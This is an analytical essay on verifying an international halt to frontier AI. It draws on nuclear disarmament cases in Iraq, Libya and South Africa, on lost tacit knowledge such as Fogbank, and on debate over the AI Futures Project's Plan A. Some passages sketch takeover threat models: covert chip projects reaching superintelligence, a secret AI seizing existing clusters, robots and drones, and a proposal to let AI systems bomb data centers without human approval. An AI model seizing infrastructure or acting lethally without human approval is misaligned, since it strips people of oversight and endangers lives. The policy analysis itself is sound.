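In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had revived its nuclear program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such program. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to revive it had decayed ever since. He still wanted to keep the expertise, and senior officials assumed he would restart the program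 once sanctions ended. The group found no written plan for this, but it found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative.

The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* and the accompanying key findings give restart times for Iraq's other weapons:

| Weapon | Time Iraq would have needed in 2003 | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents, on a small scale | A few weeks to a few months | Civilian equipment and former staff |
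| Mustard gas, in large quantities | 3 to 6 months | Available chemicals and plants |
| Nerve agents, in significant quantities | Up to 2 years | Imported phosphorus compounds |
| Nuclear weapons | No estimate | |

The short times are for weapons that Iraq could have made with civilian industrial equipment. Nuclear weapons required plants with few other uses, and the inspectors had destroyed those plants. In 1998 FAS warned that Iraq lacked only the fissile material for a bomb, but that is the part that takes longest to make.

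### Libya's crates

Libya's program was much weaker than the other two. It had worked on centrifuges since the early 1980s but did not successfully test a single centrifuge until October 2000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The equipment came mainly from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model, and parts began to arrive in large numbers in December 2002, but no rotating parts ever came. The network also supplied documents on how to design and build a bomb, but the IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on one and judged that it was unable to make the components.

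In March 2003, the month of the invasion of Iraq, Libya secretly approached British and American intelligence. In October, four Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya then let American and British experts see its sites. On December 19, it announced that it would give up its weapons program.

Paula DeSutter, who coordinated the removal for the State Department, told the US Senate that it was very fast (DeSutter 2004, *Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*). American and British teams arrived in Libya on January 18, 2004, and the bomb designs left on a chartered plane four days later. On January 26 a military transport landed in Tennessee with 55,000 pounds of cargo, including centrifuges, uranium gas and the guidance systems of Libya's longest-range missiles. According to the Department of Energy (2004), this cargo was less than 5 percent by weight of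 what the United States was recovering, but it included some of the most sensitive items.

A ship took about 1,000 tons more in March. Libya closed Tripoli's streets to civilian traffic one night so that 55 truckloads could reach the docks on time (Tobey, 2014, *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*). The Arms Control Association reported that about 13 kilograms of HEU reactor fuel went back to Russia the same month.

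American and British experts decided what to remove, and IAEA officials sealed the bomb designs and some of the centrifuge equipment. The agency then spent more than four years checking Libya's account. Libya first dated its dealings with the network to 1995. After members of the network gave a different account, it acknowledged contacts from about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Libya also left some chemical munitions off its declaration, and only the government that replaced Muammar Qaddafi's admitted this.

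No inspector published an estimate of how long Libya would have needed to restart its program. It would probably have taken ten years or more, because Libya had never run a complete cascade in two decades of effort and would have needed a new supplier after Khan's network was broken up. Most of that delay would have come from skills Libya had never acquired, and the rest from the removal of its equipment. Removing the equipment could not recover all the information, because much of the network's material, including bomb designs, existed in electronic form, and the IAEA was worried about other copies.

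### Why completeness was the harder part

Inspectors call a declaration correct if the listed items are what the state says they are, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. They can check correctness by going to each item and measuring it. Completeness is harder to check because a missing item could be in any building in the country, including those that nobody has mentioned.

The table compares how long the two tasks took.

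| State | Main dismantling or removal | Checking that nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | July 1990 to September 1991 | November 1991 to August 1994 |
| Iraq | May 1991 to February 1994 | Unfinished when inspectors left in December 1998 |
| Libya | January to March 2004 | January 2004 to September 2008 |

Even successful verification ended in qualified conclusions. For much of the history of Libya's nuclear program, the IAEA found the state's account "not inconsistent" with its own findings. The agency uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it. Inside Defense reported that DeSutter told Congress the United States had verified Libya's disarmament with "reasonable certainty". In Iraq, the IAEA said that no number of inspections could rule out hidden centrifuge components, copies of weapons documents or design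 work done on computers.

Inspectors did best where all the material had passed through one place. All of South Africa's HEU came from a single plant, so inspectors could use the plant's records to put an upper limit on how much could be missing. This is encouraging for counting AI chips, because very few fabs make most of them. Suppliers were the next best source of information, as Libya's corrected dates show.

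Destroying weapons in secret made disarmament much harder to prove. In 1991 Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons without telling the inspectors, and leaders who had decided to hide the biological program ordered all evidence of it removed. Years later the Iraq Survey Group still could not account for the remains of up to 25 biological bombs. Iraq also said it had destroyed its hidden Scud missiles in 1991. The UN could not verify this, although the group later found no evidence that any had survived. South Africa had also dismantled its bombs in secret, but it kept the plant's operating records and gave inspectors access to every site they asked to see.

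### Willing and coerced disarmament

Under coercion, Iraq had to let the IAEA blow up buildings, but it had little reason to point out the ones the agency had missed. Iraq usually admitted something only after inspectors had found it or a defector was about to reveal it. In 1997 it insisted, without explaining why, that the IAEA's five remaining questions needed no further clarification (United Nations, 1997).

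Libya falls between the other two. It volunteered, but under heavy American sanctions and after the West had seized its shipment. In her testimony, DeSutter linked the decision to a tougher American policy that included overthrowing Saddam. The Washington Institute gave more weight to the American sanctions, since the UN had permanently lifted its own in September 2003, before Libya announced its decision.

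Even willing states were not completely open. South Africa shredded its weapons papers before inspectors knew they existed, and Libya hid munitions while its officials were helping to load the planes. But both let inspectors go beyond their legal rights, and both gained from being believed. According to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led the IAEA to develop the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Libya began applying it within days of announcing that it would give up its weapons programs.

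### What other states learned

South Africa fared well after disarming. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, in 1995 and helped lead the effort to make Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. But it gave up its bombs as the Cold War ended and the fighting on its borders died down, so its example is less useful to a state that still fears its neighbors.

A government could conclude from Iraq that it should disarm openly enough for others to believe it, or that disarming brings no safety, because the invasion came after the weapons were gone.

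Libya's case has had the most influence of the three. DeSutter had hoped that Iran and North Korea would follow its example. Libyans rose against Qaddafi in February 2011. The United States and its allies began bombing his forces in March, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first airstrikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Qaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal. When John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, cited Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials angrily rejected the comparison.

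The technical record casts doubt on this reading, which assumes that Libya would have had a bomb in time to save Qaddafi by deterring outside powers from bombing him. In 2003 Libya had crates of centrifuge parts without rotors, and to have a bomb by 2011 it would have needed to progress far faster than it had in the previous twenty years. Keeping the program would also have kept the sanctions in place, and might have brought an earlier attack. A bomb would have been little use against rebels in Libya's own cities, though it might have kept foreign aircraft away from them.

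Another reading is that the bargain was at fault, because Libya could not get its equipment back from Tennessee, while Western governments could withdraw their goodwill whenever they chose. President Bush had promised better relations and said he hoped Libya would regain a secure and respected place among nations, but he had not guaranteed its protection. A state might accept that Libya was nowhere near a bomb and still refuse a similar bargain.

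Tobey draws a more favorable conclusion, that disarmament made it harder for Qaddafi to use chemical weapons against the uprising. The American team first saw his mustard gas in plastic jugs, in warehouses secured only by padlocks. At the team's insistence, Libya moved about ten tons of it to a desert bunker.

Leaders may also have cited Libya to justify what they had already decided. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the bombing of Libya, so Qaddafi's fall cannot explain why it built them. His fall may still have made giving them up even less attractive.

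## Dispersing teams and the loss of practical knowledge

When inspectors blew up Iraq's enrichment plants, the scientists who had worked there kept their skills. An agreement on AI could try to weaken such skills by breaking up the teams that train large models and make advanced chips. How much this would slow a restart depends largely on how much of the teams' knowledge is tacit, since anyone can copy what is written down.

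### The case for "uninventing" the bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 journal article that the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. They reasoned that if written knowledge were enough, any state with nuclear material and a detailed design could easily build a bomb. MacKenzie reprinted the article with light edits in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

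In 1942, the physicists planning the Los Alamos laboratory first planned for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill had proved just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

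Researchers who interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories learned that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and found it impossible.

Later programs had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, and most had some help, but none was faster than the first.

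| Program | Help from an earlier program | From start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | Diagram and description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 4 years |
| Britain | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 years |
| France | Some scientists who had helped produce nuclear material for the American project | 5 years |
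| China | Soviet training and plant designs, and shredded but legible notes on implosion | About 9 years |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Britain at first planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 its program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for about two generations, the tacit knowledge involved might disappear. A state could still build the weapons, but it would have to reinvent much of the work. They compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. Later work on disarmament, such as *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside ending its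 institutions and supply of materials.

### Objections to the argument

All five programs in the table succeeded, and each country's first test worked. The friction therefore delayed them by years, not decades. Even that delay is hard to interpret, because every program had to produce its own nuclear material while it designed the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken.

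They also raise three objections to their own argument. A state that knows a bomb is possible will persist through early failures. It can find relevant skills elsewhere, for example in nuclear power plants or among engineers who design armor-piercing charges. And it might settle for a crude weapon that takes less skill to build.

Another weakness of the interviews is that many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that computers could not replace their judgment supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the few who favored a ban also thought judgment was important. But most of those interviewed had worked on compact, highly refined warheads, which tolerate less error than simple ones.

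A bomb program also needs more than skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists other requirements, including nuclear material, money, computing power and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

### Two years to relearn Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and later dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and there were few written records, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

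NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, which opened about a year late, around early 2006. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. Los Alamos eventually traced the problem to an impurity in one ingredient. The modern process removed the impurity, and the original workers had never known that the material depended on it.

The first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the idle assembly plant ready.

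Accounts differ on how much of this was due to lost skill. An article in Los Alamos's journal said NNSA had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. NNSA denied having lost the recipe but admitted that the departures had made the work harder, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). GAO mainly blamed poor management and noted that the plant's late opening matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly.

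The dates support GAO. NNSA has said that it had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008, about two years after the plant opened, and that is as long as it had originally allowed. So relearning how to make one material took roughly two years, with a pilot line, some records and little urgency until the final year. NNSA says the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

Plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, are a less clear example of lost practical knowledge. The United States stopped mass-producing them in 1989. Los Alamos later made at most 11 a year, against a goal of 50 to 80 a year by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production*. But the government had proposed several larger plants and completed none, so a lack of facilities may explain more of the shortfall than a loss of skills.

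### Paying and detaining weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994, and a similar center opened in Kyiv. The centers paid weapons scientists to do civilian research at home. The Moscow center spent more than $800 million over about two decades on projects involving about 70,000 people, or a little over $11,000 per person.

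The evaluations were mixed. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less willing. But in 2007 American auditors found that more than half the scientists paid by a related Department of Energy program had never claimed any experience with weapons. Some institutes also told the auditors that the money helped them recruit younger staff. Russia left the Moscow center in 2015.

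These programs were meant to stop knowledge from spreading, partly by keeping Russia's own teams together. An AI agreement that dissolved teams might make it harder for a state to restart, but it would risk sending that state's former engineers to help another state start. This may not take many defectors. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where newer nuclear programs found their workers, if not among unemployed Soviet scientists. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges in the 1970s while working for a Dutch company.

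In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraq's weapons scientists in private and take them abroad with their families. After the 2003 invasion, American forces detained several leading scientists, two of them for about two and a half years. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge work, handed over plans and parts that he had buried in his garden in 1991, and then moved to the United States. In December 2003 the State Department started a program to employ Iraqi weapons scientists, with only $2 million at first.

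### Research bans and other proposals for AI

The MIRI draft would ban research that advances toward superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The first category includes better training algorithms, and the second would presumably include a method for training across hidden computers. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to enforce the bans partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The bans would end much of what the leading labs do, but they wouldn't require any company to dissolve.

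Some campaigners for a halt would go further and break up the labs and the companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Others would forbid people to found new labs, or penalize researchers who share new methods. An agreement could also follow the science centers' example by paying former staff to do other work, on condition that they report new employers and long trips abroad.

Paying 10,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $5 billion a year, or about 1 percent of what it would cost to compensate American owners for nine tenths of their chips.

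### Chip engineers

Dispersing chip engineers would probably delay a rebuild more than dispersing AI researchers. Making a leading-edge processor takes hundreds of steps. Engineers adjust these steps for months to raise the share of working chips, and their companies publish little of what they learn. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, none of whom knows the whole process. Its first Arizona fab ran short of skilled workers even though the company could send engineers from Taiwan.

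Judging by Fogbank, each step that depended on an unrecorded habit could take a couple of years to recover. Engineers could work on many steps at once and would start with far better records than NNSA had. But a new chip has to pass through every step, so a single unsolved problem could delay it.

All this assumes that the fabs are closed. If they stayed open and made phone processors on the same machines, their teams would practice nearly the same skills every day. Dissolving the groups that design AI chips would add little delay whether or not the fabs closed, because a state that had kept the files could reuse an old design. The engineers who service EUV machines would be harder to replace than the chip designers.

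### AI researchers

Much of what AI researchers know is already public. Developers have released model weights, training code and long technical reports, and the makers of Marin 535B trained their model in the open. Large private collections of training tasks and the skill of keeping a huge cluster running spread less easily. The software changes that sped up training on JUPITER took skill of this kind, but a state that kept the software would keep most of the speedup.

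Newcomers have caught up quickly. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and had a model near the state of the art by the end of 2024. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would reach the American frontier in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These rivals would mostly lack the leaders' staff. A state that kept its chips but lost every frontier researcher might therefore need around two years to recover, and much less if it could call some of them back.

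Researchers could also stay in practice during a halt, since the MIRI draft exempts the smallest training runs from oversight. The research ban would forbid some of this work, but inspectors would struggle to detect small experiments. Working with a few chips would not, however, teach anyone how to manage 100,000 chips.

Skills can fade within a few years. During a voluntary pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, some senior American designers left, and younger ones came to trust their computer models too much. A later test showed that the models had badly underestimated the effects of aging on many warheads. AI researchers are mostly young, so many could return after a ten-year halt, though their skills would be rusty. After forty years nearly all of them would have retired, whether or not an agreement had dispersed them.

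### Can AI systems replace a dispersed team?

AI systems already write most of the code at the leading labs and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A state that restarted AI development could use existing models to write training software, diagnose failures and teach new staff what the old reports contain.

Current models are weaker at open-ended research, such as inventing a better training method, but this would matter less in a restart because the state could begin by repeating a run that had worked before. Engineers could still get help from models even if most AI chips were destroyed. The memory of 16 H100s can hold a model with 600 billion weights, so a small hidden cluster could serve at least a few engineers.

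Models would help less in a fab. They could search measurements for the cause of a fault, but someone would still have to install, clean and repair the machines. Models trained on public text would also lack whatever TSMC never published. A state that had kept a fab's internal records could give them to a model, which is a reason to destroy the records. But inspectors might need those records, just as they relied on old production records to check South Africa's nuclear declaration.

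### What people would have to give up

A ban on research would restrict what people may study and publish. Barring people from working in their own field would punish them even though they had broken no law. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course is riskier. Reporting duties would have to cover tens of thousands of AI researchers and perhaps several times as many chip engineers, possibly for the rest of their careers.

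Restrictions on publishing can also backfire. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government eventually lost, and the case drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm parts of it. A researcher for a civil liberties group then found a secret weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

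Inspectors could confirm that a lab had closed and ask its former staff what they were doing now, but they could not measure what those people still knew or distinguish private conversations about algorithms from other private conversations. Whistleblowers would be more useful, but mainly in countries where they could speak safely.

### How much warning dispersal adds

Whether dispersal lengthens a rebuild depends on what else the state has lost. Suppose an AI lab takes six months to reassemble, and retraining a fab's staff adds twelve months to reopening it. Both figures are guesses. With the earlier estimates of 16 months for the first chips from closed fabs and five months for installation, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take this many months:

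| Teams dispersed | Chips in cold storage | All chips shredded, fabs closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 21 |
| AI labs | 11 | 21 |
| Fab staff | 5 | 33 |
| Both | 11 | 33 |

If the chips are gone, the state can reassemble its AI researchers while it waits for new chips, so dispersing the researchers adds no time to the rebuild. Dispersing fab staff does add time, the full twelve months, because nobody can make chips until those staff are back at work.

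Even these delays might give other states little extra warning. A government could secretly contact its former engineers before it broke a seal or reopened a fab. Satellite images wouldn't reveal those contacts, so the extra months could pass before anyone noticed. Reporting duties could help if hundreds of former colleagues suddenly changed jobs or stopped filing reports, but a government ready to break the agreement could tell them to keep filing.

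## Whether a longer rebuild time would make an agreement hold

A state that needs years to rebuild frontier AI gains little in the short run by leaving an agreement, so it might be less tempted to leave. But if every other state also needs years, a hidden cluster becomes more valuable, so a state might be more tempted to cheat. Researchers argued about both effects in the summer of 2026, after the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published Plan A. The plan would let the world's computing capacity grow enormously during a slowdown.

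### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, recommends a plan in the form of a story. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without government action. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves and make companies publish their research, but would keep building data centers. After about five years, they would pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and use it to work on controlling stronger systems. They would go on to superintelligence once they were very confident that this problem was solved. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, defended the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author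 returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors give it a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

Plan S is a halt. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, is most sympathetic to a version that lasts at least three to five years, followed by much slower progress than under Plan A. He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects agreements to fail. He puts the chance that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35 to 40 percent, with wide error bars, and thinks the two outcomes are about equally likely. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would be about 9 percent, and a deal would have a 15 percent chance of lasting twenty years intact.

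If Plan S collapsed after three years, researchers would have gained time but done much less useful work than under Plan A, which would have given them three years of help from improving AI systems. Lifland also guesses that Plan S would be more fragile, because better AI could supply tools that stabilize a deal. If the risk of collapse were very low, he would consider the plans close in value, and Plan S might be better.

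Supporters of a halt reply that "don't train new AI" is a rule governments can follow, whereas Plan A requires regulators to judge correctly, year after year, which new systems are safe. They cite human cloning as a technology that governments have held back. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and he says people who strongly share that fear should choose Plan S.

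### A halt that destroys the hardware

In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter responded to the argument about collapse by suggesting that a halt could include dispersing the teams and destroying a large share of existing chips, the fabs, the leading EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines. If the agreement then failed, the commenter expected states to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again, during which they could revive the agreement.

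The estimate is high but not absurd. If fabs and toolmakers were destroyed, the earlier estimate was that the first new chips would take 5 to 12 years, and building a cluster and training a model would add perhaps another year. But this assumes that everything on the commenter's list is eliminated. If the toolmakers survive, the wait for chips falls to about three years, and if fabs with older lithography machines survive, it may be only a few months.

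A longer rebuild gives governments more time to revive a failed agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10 percent chance of doing so each year. The chance of a revival would be 65 percent over a ten-year rebuild, but only 7 percent over the eight months that fabs still in operation would need to replace nine tenths of the world's chips. A long rebuild also makes leaving the agreement less attractive to a president or party leader who expects to be out of office before the first new cluster starts running.

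Another commenter thought Plan S as written made collapse more dangerous than necessary, because it seemed to let fabs expand and chip research continue. If a halt ended after decades of better and cheaper chips, the race that followed could be much faster than the one it had stopped. This commenter would reduce the number of chips and fab capacity and ban research on more efficient chips.

Kokotajlo said the proposal to dismantle the supply chain was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but he was unsure because of what a secret project could do.

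### What 100,000 hidden chips could do

Kokotajlo argued that under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips gains little strategic advantage because everyone else has so many more, but that it might gain a lot once the supply chain is gone. He imagined a 2040 in which the economy has recovered and people have learned to live without computers, but long negotiations over how to restart AI safely have still not produced a result. The covert project has improved its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and would probably have superintelligence within a few years of that. He added that his project's models of such situations didn't clearly favor either plan.

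The table compares a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents with the declared stock. For the declared stock, it uses the scenario's figure of 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide in early 2029 and assumes that this grows a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A.

| Situation | Declared stock | Declared chips per hidden chip | Others' wait for enough chips to compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A in 2033 | 20 billion | 200,000 | None |
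| Halt, all chips kept | 200 million | 2,000 | None |
| Halt, 90% shredded | 20 million | 200 | None |
| Halt, 99% shredded | 2 million | 20 | None |
| Halt, all chips, fabs and toolmakers destroyed | 0 | 0 | Perhaps 5 to 12 years |

Kokotajlo's objection is therefore strongest against total destruction. If governments kept 1 percent of the chips under joint guard, they could still outmatch the hidden cluster twenty to one. But whoever seized that reserve could restart almost at once, so the rebuild time would again depend on guards and seals.

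Having fewer rivals doesn't give the covert project more computing capacity. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research. If five companies shared that half equally, which is an assumption, each would have 20 million, compared with the covert project's 100,000. Algorithms ten times better would give the project the equivalent of a twentieth of one company's old capacity, and algorithms a hundred times better would give it half. Kokotajlo's story is much more plausible with the hundredfold improvement, the upper end of his range. To reach that in ten years, the project would have to improve its algorithms by 58 percent a year. The whole field has improved its algorithms about threefold a year, but with vastly more people and chips. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that sudden leaps in design that work with little computing capacity have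 been rare.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that ten times as much computing capacity makes this process about five times as fast. The rule implies that a project with a 200th of a company's chips would need about 40 years to do what the company could do in one. A project with 500,000 chips would need 13 years. That roughly fits Plan A's branch about a secret Chinese project, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents and, by one reader's estimate, succeeds around 2044. The rule probably overstates the delay in the years when people still do most of the research, since they can make some progress with few chips.

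So the size of the hidden stock matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent, out of 200 million, is 3 million chips. In the unlikely case that one government gathered them all, it would need about four years by the same rule.

The commenter who proposed dismantling the supply chain was less worried about covert projects. Governments that had destroyed their own EUV machines would be genuinely afraid of AI, the commenter argued, and might not start one. If a government did, the commenter thought spies had a better than 70 percent chance of finding the project, and that other states would then very likely bomb it. Most of the hidden chips would fail after about five years and could not be replaced. A superintelligence would also need robots and factories, which other states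 would notice, unless it could build weapons from almost nothing. Under Plan A, by contrast, a smarter secret AI could take over clusters, robots and drones that already existed.

That last point may be the best argument for the halt, since it concerns what a cheater could do after succeeding. The argument about failing chips is weaker. If chips fail at random after five years on average, 13,500 of 100,000 would still work after ten years, but the owner could keep some switched off as spares. The 70 percent chance of detection is a guess. If the United States and China each ran a covert project, and spies had an independent 70 percent chance of finding each one, at least one would escape detection about half the time.

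Another participant doubted that fear would stop governments from cheating, because each country could gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed, however low the limit. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. Some do, but Iraq and Syria hid weapons under far more intrusive inspections than either superpower has accepted.

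Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Three or four of them ended with nearly all data centers shut down by international agreement while the United States, China or both ran small covert projects on smuggled chips. Players risk nothing by cheating, so this is only weak evidence of how governments would behave. But the exercises show that people asked to think like American or Chinese leaders sometimes cheat even after agreeing to a shutdown.

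Kokotajlo also argues that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with 100,000 chips, the leading companies could presumably do so within months. This is a reason to worry less about small clusters, or more about large ones.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder. Computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the rule of thumb above, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it failed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). More companies and countries would also be able to start one.

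One reader of the Forethought essay objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If a tenth of that year's work consisted of waiting for experiments that more chips couldn't speed up, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. The growth in computing capacity would still make collapse far more dangerous, but most of the added danger would come by 2033, and little from the second hundredfold increase.

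How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson writes that making an intelligence explosion faster can't make things much worse if it is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone. But the extra hardware could make things much worse if the risk of extinction were 10 percent and scarce computing capacity would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion.

### Threatening to destroy data centers

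Plan A is meant to contain this danger by letting each superpower destroy the other's new data centers. Kokotajlo would place the data centers in third countries, which he thinks lowers the risk of a world war, and would have their chips stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code.

Davidson doubts this would work. By 2040 a cheater might finish before anyone detected the violation, or copy its models elsewhere before losing the data centers. He is most concerned that the other side would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear states from attacking first, but under Plan A it might keep a state from punishing a cheater, since the state would lose its own data centers in return. To make the threat credible, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval. Many governments would probably find that more alarming than the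 original problem.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that governments can use radar to check whether missiles are in the air, but would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. One country might also depend less on AI chips than the other and trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. And the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, apart from leaders bargaining with and threatening each other.

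Kokotajlo thinks the cost of destroying data centers should be enormous, so that governments do it only to stop something worse, not over a tariff dispute. He concedes that governments might hesitate if a rival's project seemed probably safe, and that they might turn out to be wrong. Even then, he argues, the world would have gained several years of slower progress and open research.

Destroying hardware at the start of an agreement avoids the credibility problem because nobody has to carry out a threat later. Leaders would make the decision when support for the agreement was strongest and before most of the economy ran on the chips. Destroying the chips would still be expensive, at several hundred billion dollars for American chips alone, but much less expensive than losing the data centers that would exist in the 2030s under Plan A.

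### Hardware is easier to add than to remove

Davidson would begin with the reverse of Plan A, banning new chips and fabs and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could still build more hardware later if they decided they needed it. But if they had started with hardware and found they couldn't verify the agreement, they would have to persuade owners to destroy very expensive data centers and fabs.

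Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He still prefers to add hardware, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new designs to break safety methods more often than larger versions of familiar designs would. And a safe method might need ten times as much computing capacity as an unsafe one. That would be feasible with abundant chips but would slow progress tenfold without them.

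Chips and algorithmic advances are both hard to undo. A ban on new hardware combined with slow software progress would leave a smaller problem than Plan A if it collapsed early, but after twenty years the accumulated algorithms might be as dangerous as the chips.

Davidson's argument is a better case for capping hardware than for destroying it. A state that has stopped building fabs can start again within a few years, but if it has destroyed its fabs and toolmakers, adding hardware is no longer easy either.

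### Unequal losses

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, so equal percentage cuts would preserve its advantage but cost its companies about seven times as much. The United States would also lose its control over chipmaking. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* says TSMC has resisted Chinese espionage that succeeded in other industries. If everyone had to rebuild from nothing, the country with more power plants, factories and experience in making older chips might win. The LessWrong critique lists all of these among China's strengths.

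Leaving the hardware alone wouldn't protect the American lead either. Forethought warns that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms, and that China might then win if the deal broke down.

China has its own reasons to refuse. The critique argues that China is a confident, rising power about eight months behind in AI and may not believe it needs such an invasive deal to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo agrees that a state falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader. But a state that is catching up will want to wait. Both would also remember that Libya's government gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011.

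### Who destroys first

Kokotajlo now regrets that Plan A begins with a Chinese-American deal. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that the United States would be more likely to get one if it had already regulated its own companies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing capacity to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers copy so much American work.

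The leader can also go first in destroying chips without losing its lead, as long as the installments are small enough. Suppose each country destroys 90 percent of its original stock in ten equal installments, and the United States always goes first. Just before China's last installment, the United States has 10 percent of its chips left and China has 19 percent, so the American advantage has fallen from 7:1 to less than 4:1. If China always goes first, the advantage rises to more than 13:1 just before the last American installment. Late installments are risky because each is a large share of the remaining chips.

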